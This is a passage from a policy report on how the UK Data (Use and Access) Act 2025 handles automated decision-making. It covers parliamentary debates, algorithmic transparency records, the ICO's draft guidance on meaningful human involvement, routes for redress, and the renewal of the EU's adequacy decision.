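Lord Holmes thought they would not. In the first Lords debate, Holmes, in *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, summed up clause 80 as "It's over to you, pal", and asked how people could assert a right if they did not know automation was involved. In committee, Lord Kamall, a Conservative, described applying for an account with an online bank. Two weeks later, the bank told him through the app that it had rejected him and that by law it did not have to explain why.

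The government answered that the bill gave people a right to be told about a decision. Public Law Project replied that the bill did not say when or how, and that an organisation might put generic information in an obscure privacy notice. It wanted a personal notice, with reasons, at the time of the decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute drafted a test requiring the reasons to identify which of the person's data had probably influenced the result, or what change in the data would have produced a better one. The woman refused a loan might learn that a missed payment in March had counted against her, or that she would have succeeded with £2,000 more income. She could then check whether she had really missed the payment.

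Lord Lucas, another Conservative, argued that automation makes it easier to give explanations, because employers do not have time to write to each of hundreds of applicants but software can do it for them. This assumes that the software can accurately explain its own results, which is doubtful for the opaque systems that worried Public Law Project. If an organisation cannot explain a refusal, that may be a reason not to automate the decision, but the bill did not prohibit automation in such cases.

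Public registers let researchers, journalists and lawyers find out which systems exist, even if no individual has complained. The UK has a standard format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use. Government policy requires departments to use it, but no statute does. The 16 largest ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs were due to publish their first records by the end of July 2024.

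| Date | Official records | Known uses of automation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | 8 published | At least 74 areas of use, found by Public Law Project | Viscount Colville, in Parallel Parliament |
| 17 December 2024 | 14 more published | No new count | Lord Vallance, in Parallel Parliament |
| Early 2025 | More published, total not given | 55 further tools missing from the official site | Public Law Project |

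The figures do not give a compliance rate, because Viscount Colville compared published records with areas of use, and one area may involve several tools. Some tools also do not take decisions alone. The gap was still wide, and it probably understated the problem, because Public Law Project could count only what it had found through freedom of information requests and tip-offs.

One of the missing tools is a machine learning model that the DWP uses to pick out suspicious applications for advances on Universal Credit. The DWP's own analysis found disparities in wrongful referrals by age, marital status, disability and other characteristics. The DWP said this raised no immediate concern about discrimination. Viscount Colville told the committee that nobody outside the department could verify the claim because so little information was available. In early 2025 the DWP had still not published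 a record for the tool, according to Public Law Project.

Some of the published records gave little information about how well the tools performed. Baroness Freeman, a crossbench peer, found that the record for a tool that identifies exporters listed the test methods but not the results. Another record, for a trial in Cambridgeshire, gave only the supplier's figure of 43.5% average precision in a test environment. Lord Vallance conceded that the records were not yet in the state the government wanted.

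Viscount Colville proposed a power to make the standard compulsory. Lord Clement-Jones proposed that public authorities should publish details of their systems, and Baroness Freeman wanted those details to include how well the systems perform in real use. Labour had backed a statutory duty in opposition but relied on spending controls in office. Under these controls, a team that asks for money for a relevant tool must first commit to publishing a record. Public Law Project found that the controls do not cover tools already in use or projects too small to need approval, and that departments can seek exemptions that the public cannot see. In Canada, where a similar duty rests on internal policy, the government had published 25 assessments by February 2025, while an independent register listed 303 systems.

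Lord Vallance pointed to the new records and to a planned government service for testing AI models before release. When Baroness Freeman asked whether the results would be public, he said he expected the government to publish as much as it could. Lord Clement-Jones did not move his amendment. In the Commons, Victoria Collins, with the support of JUSTICE, proposed public registers and a right to a personalised explanation, but the Act contains neither.

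In 2021 the Law Society welcomed compulsory reporting by public authorities, and in 2023 it called for mandatory disclosure, so its general view was close to that of the peers who wanted a statutory duty. It made no recorded statement on their amendments or on whether a private lender should have to give reasons for an automated refusal.

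## What has happened to the Law Society's concerns since the Act

### The power to define human involvement

The minister's power to define meaningful human involvement is now in force, but no minister appears to have used it. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government and data, signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 29 January 2026, and Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February. The old Article 22 safeguards still apply to earlier decisions, so a woman refused a loan by software on 4 February keeps her rights under them even if she contests the refusal in the summer.

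No regulations made or proposed under Article 22D were publicly known by early December 2026. A department could be preparing some privately, but it could not bring them into force without the public knowing. The minister must first consult the ICO, and both Houses must then approve the text, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), its latest ruling on UK data protection law.

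Ministers did make regulations about automated decisions in April 2026, but under a different power. These regulations require the ICO to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. According to UK Parliament's *Data Protection Act 2018 (Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence) Regulations 2026* (2026), they followed the negative procedure, so they needed no vote in either House. According to a law firm's analysis, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the regulations refer to Article 22C only to define automated decision-making. They therefore do not change what counts as meaningful human involvement.

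Article 22D has therefore not led to the dilution the Law Society feared. The Law Society's point about legal certainty still stands as long as ministers hold the power.

### What the regulator counts as meaningful

With no regulations, the most detailed account of the term is the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance dated 31 March 2026 ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The ICO says that a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

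- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, because a decision that nobody checks has no human involvement. A lender that reviews one refusal in twenty still makes the other nineteen by machine alone. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

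The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software analyses spending and repayment history and immediately decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit. An employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats the decision as solely automated because the employee's review comes too late.

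This draft is close to what the Law Society wanted in 2023, when it said people who oversee AI need skills, knowledge and authority. The employee who spends ten seconds on each refused loan would probably fail the ICO's tests, even with full authority to overrule the software, because ten seconds is hardly long enough to consider an applicant's data. But the ICO sets no minimum time. The Society had also asked for reviewers to have resources, and a trained reviewer with 300 files a day may not have enough.

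In recruitment, it can be hard to tell whether a decision had meaningful human involvement. The ICO observes in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its findings on hiring tools, that one process can treat candidates differently. A hiring manager may weigh up the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because the software gave a low score. The first decision has meaningful human involvement, but the second may not. If it does not, the employer would owe the safeguards to the rejected candidate, who is also more likely to want them.

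The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), also a draft, refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and to uncertainty about the scope of the rules and about the safeguards. The inconsistency gives some support to the Society's 2023 complaint that the law did not define its terms clearly enough.

One passage in the ICO's draft guidance could narrow the protection without any action by a minister. The ICO says that software takes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it applies a rule set by a person. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a machine reject the others. The safeguards are not needed there, but a lender might argue that a fixed minimum income is the same kind of rule, and that software rejecting everyone below it takes no decision. The ICO does not discuss that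 case. Its other examples, including the automatic refusal of online credit, suggest that it would resist the argument, but it could usefully say so in the final guidance.

The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft from 31 March to 29 May. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps, so at least part of this work seems unfinished.

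### The statutory code

Lord Vallance had promised peers a code of practice, and the duty to write one took effect on 12 May 2026. As far as is known, the ICO has not published a draft. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the introduction to its draft guidance, that the guidance will inform the code.

The regulations leave most of the code's content to the ICO. The code must include guidance on good practice in handling children's data, and the panel that examines it may not consider national security matters, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. Murray told the Commons science committee in a letter of 21 April that the code would be non-binding and the ICO needed discretion because technology changes fast, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital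 Government and Data* (2026).

The code will carry more weight than the term "non-binding" suggests. Arnold & Porter expect it to have the same status as the ICO's existing codes on children and data sharing, which courts must take into account where relevant and the ICO must have regard to in its own enforcement. A lender that ignored the code would not break the law by that alone, but it would have to explain why if the ICO or a court examined its conduct.

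The code addresses the Law Society's concern better than guidance does, because it will be harder to disregard and Parliament will see it. The concern remains, however, because regulations under Article 22D would be law and would override any conflicting part of the code.

### What a person can demand, and from whom

If software refuses a woman's loan application, she has to go to the lender first, because the four safeguards in Article 22C are duties on the organisation that took the decision. The regulator, the ICO, has gone further than the government on the first safeguard, the duty to inform. Ministers said in the Explanatory Notes that a general notice could be enough. In its draft guidance on the safeguards, the ICO says that organisations must give information about the particular decision and may not simply repeat their privacy notice. A loan applicant might need to know which data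 the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the software identified. The lender should also tell her whether it used profiling and whether data from another company influenced the result.

If the final guidance keeps this, it will meet much of campaigners' demand for personal explanations, which Parliament did not write into the Act. But the guidance would still rest on the regulator's interpretation of a short phrase, "information about decisions", and a lender could ask a court to adopt the government's interpretation instead.

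When the lender tells her about the refusal, it must explain how to challenge it. She can then send evidence that the software lacked, ask for a person to review the case and contest the outcome, all in one message. The reviewer needs the same authority and training as someone involved before a decision, and should look at her new evidence as well as the original data. The ICO expects a response within one month, or three if the case is complex or she has made several requests. It also advises organisations to track how often reviewers change the result, since frequent changes may mean the system is faulty. This advice partly meets the Law Society's wish for people to find and correct errors in the software itself.

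If she is unhappy with how the lender has handled her data or request, she can complain to it formally. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to make this easy, for instance with an electronic form. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, take appropriate steps without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. These duties cover data protection complaints in general, so they can also help someone whose case an official decided with the aid of software.

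She can then complain to the ICO, but she may not get far. In August 2025 the regulator proposed to prioritise complaints and pursue some further than others, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks. By June 2026 critics were threatening legal action, accusing it of "ignoring" thousands of complaints and comparing the new system to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The ICO receives about 40,000 complaints a year, by the European Commission's figure, so some sorting is hard to avoid. But a complaint about one refused loan is likely to rank low unless many other applicants report the same lender.

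The Commission also counted 12 fines and 12 enforcement notices issued by the ICO since mid-2021. The three fines it describes concerned children's data and poor security, not automated decisions.

The remaining option is to go to court, where a judge can order an organisation to respect a person's data protection rights, and people can claim compensation for damage, including distress. For a small loan, the cost of a case could easily exceed what the applicant stood to gain. In 2023 the Law Society called for "regulator-guided appeal mechanisms". The present arrangements only partly provide these, because the ICO writes guidance on how organisations should hear challenges, but the lender still hears the challenge to its own decision.

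The Article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so people subject to those decisions have fewer rights. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, looks instead to the Tameside duty, a public law rule that decision-makers must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. If a council officer relied on a risk score to refuse housing benefit, the claimant could argue that the duty required the officer to ask how the score was produced. The duty does not apply to private lenders, and claimants who do not know about a score will not think to invoke it.

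### EU adequacy

The Law Society's most pressing concern in June 2025, that the UK could lose its EU adequacy status, has had the best outcome so far. The EU's adequacy decision was due to lapse that month, but the European Commission had extended it to 27 December 2025 to allow time to assess the finished Act. On 19 December, the Commission renewed the decision until 27 December 2031.

The test is whether UK law gives protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The Commission was satisfied on automated decisions for two reasons. First, people can still obtain human intervention after any solely automated significant decision, whether or not it uses special category data. Second, an organisation that collects data in the EU will usually make any automated decision itself, in the EU and under EU law. For example, a French bank that stores its customers' records in Britain must still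 follow the original Article 22 when it automatically refuses a customer a loan.

The second reason limits what can be concluded from the renewal about protection for people in Britain. The Commission considered whether the reform endangers data from the EU, and concluded that the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to affect that data. This does not establish whether the new articles protect a British applicant as well as the old one did.

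The first reason is less secure than it looks, because the right to human intervention applies to every *solely automated* significant decision, and Article 22D lets a minister change which decisions those are. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, had raised this two months earlier in its *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025). The EDPB accepted that Article 22C requires adequate safeguards, but noted that the new approach had "yet to be tested in practice". It called the scope of the powers over the two definitions "unclear" and asked the Commission to analyse them. It welcomed the separate power over safeguards, which ministers cannot use to weaken them.

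This is close to the Law Society's objection, though the EDPB did not predict that a minister would weaken the human role. The Commission's final decision describes the power and the checks on it, but not how far a minister could go in declaring human involvement meaningful. In it, the Commission does promise "special attention" to new regulations of this kind.

If UK data protection fell too far, the Commission would first ask the UK to correct the problem, normally within three months. It could then suspend, repeal or narrow its adequacy decision. A minister who planned to treat a ten-second human check as meaningful would have to consider this risk, but it is a fairly weak deterrent while the Commission believes that few decisions about people in the EU depend on these rules.

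The Society's other worry about adequacy, which Lord Bassam quoted in the Lords, was that the bill deregulated transfers of data abroad. The EDPB was also uneasy about this. The Act's new test for approving a destination country omits some factors that were in the old one, such as the country's rules on public authorities' access to data. The Commission answered that the new list is not exhaustive and that the present UK government had confirmed it would still consider those rules, although the Act does not expressly require this.

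The Commission must review the decision at least every four years, so the first review should come by the end of 2029. The European Commission (2025) said that EDPB representatives would take part.

### The Law Society's statements since June 2025

The Law Society's last known statement on these matters was about the new Act and came the day after Royal Assent. No later comment by the Society is known on Article 22D, the ICO's draft guidance, the planned code or the renewal of adequacy. The Society may have responded to the ICO's consultation in spring 2026, but the ICO said it might publish organisations' responses in full or only in summary, so any submission may not be public.
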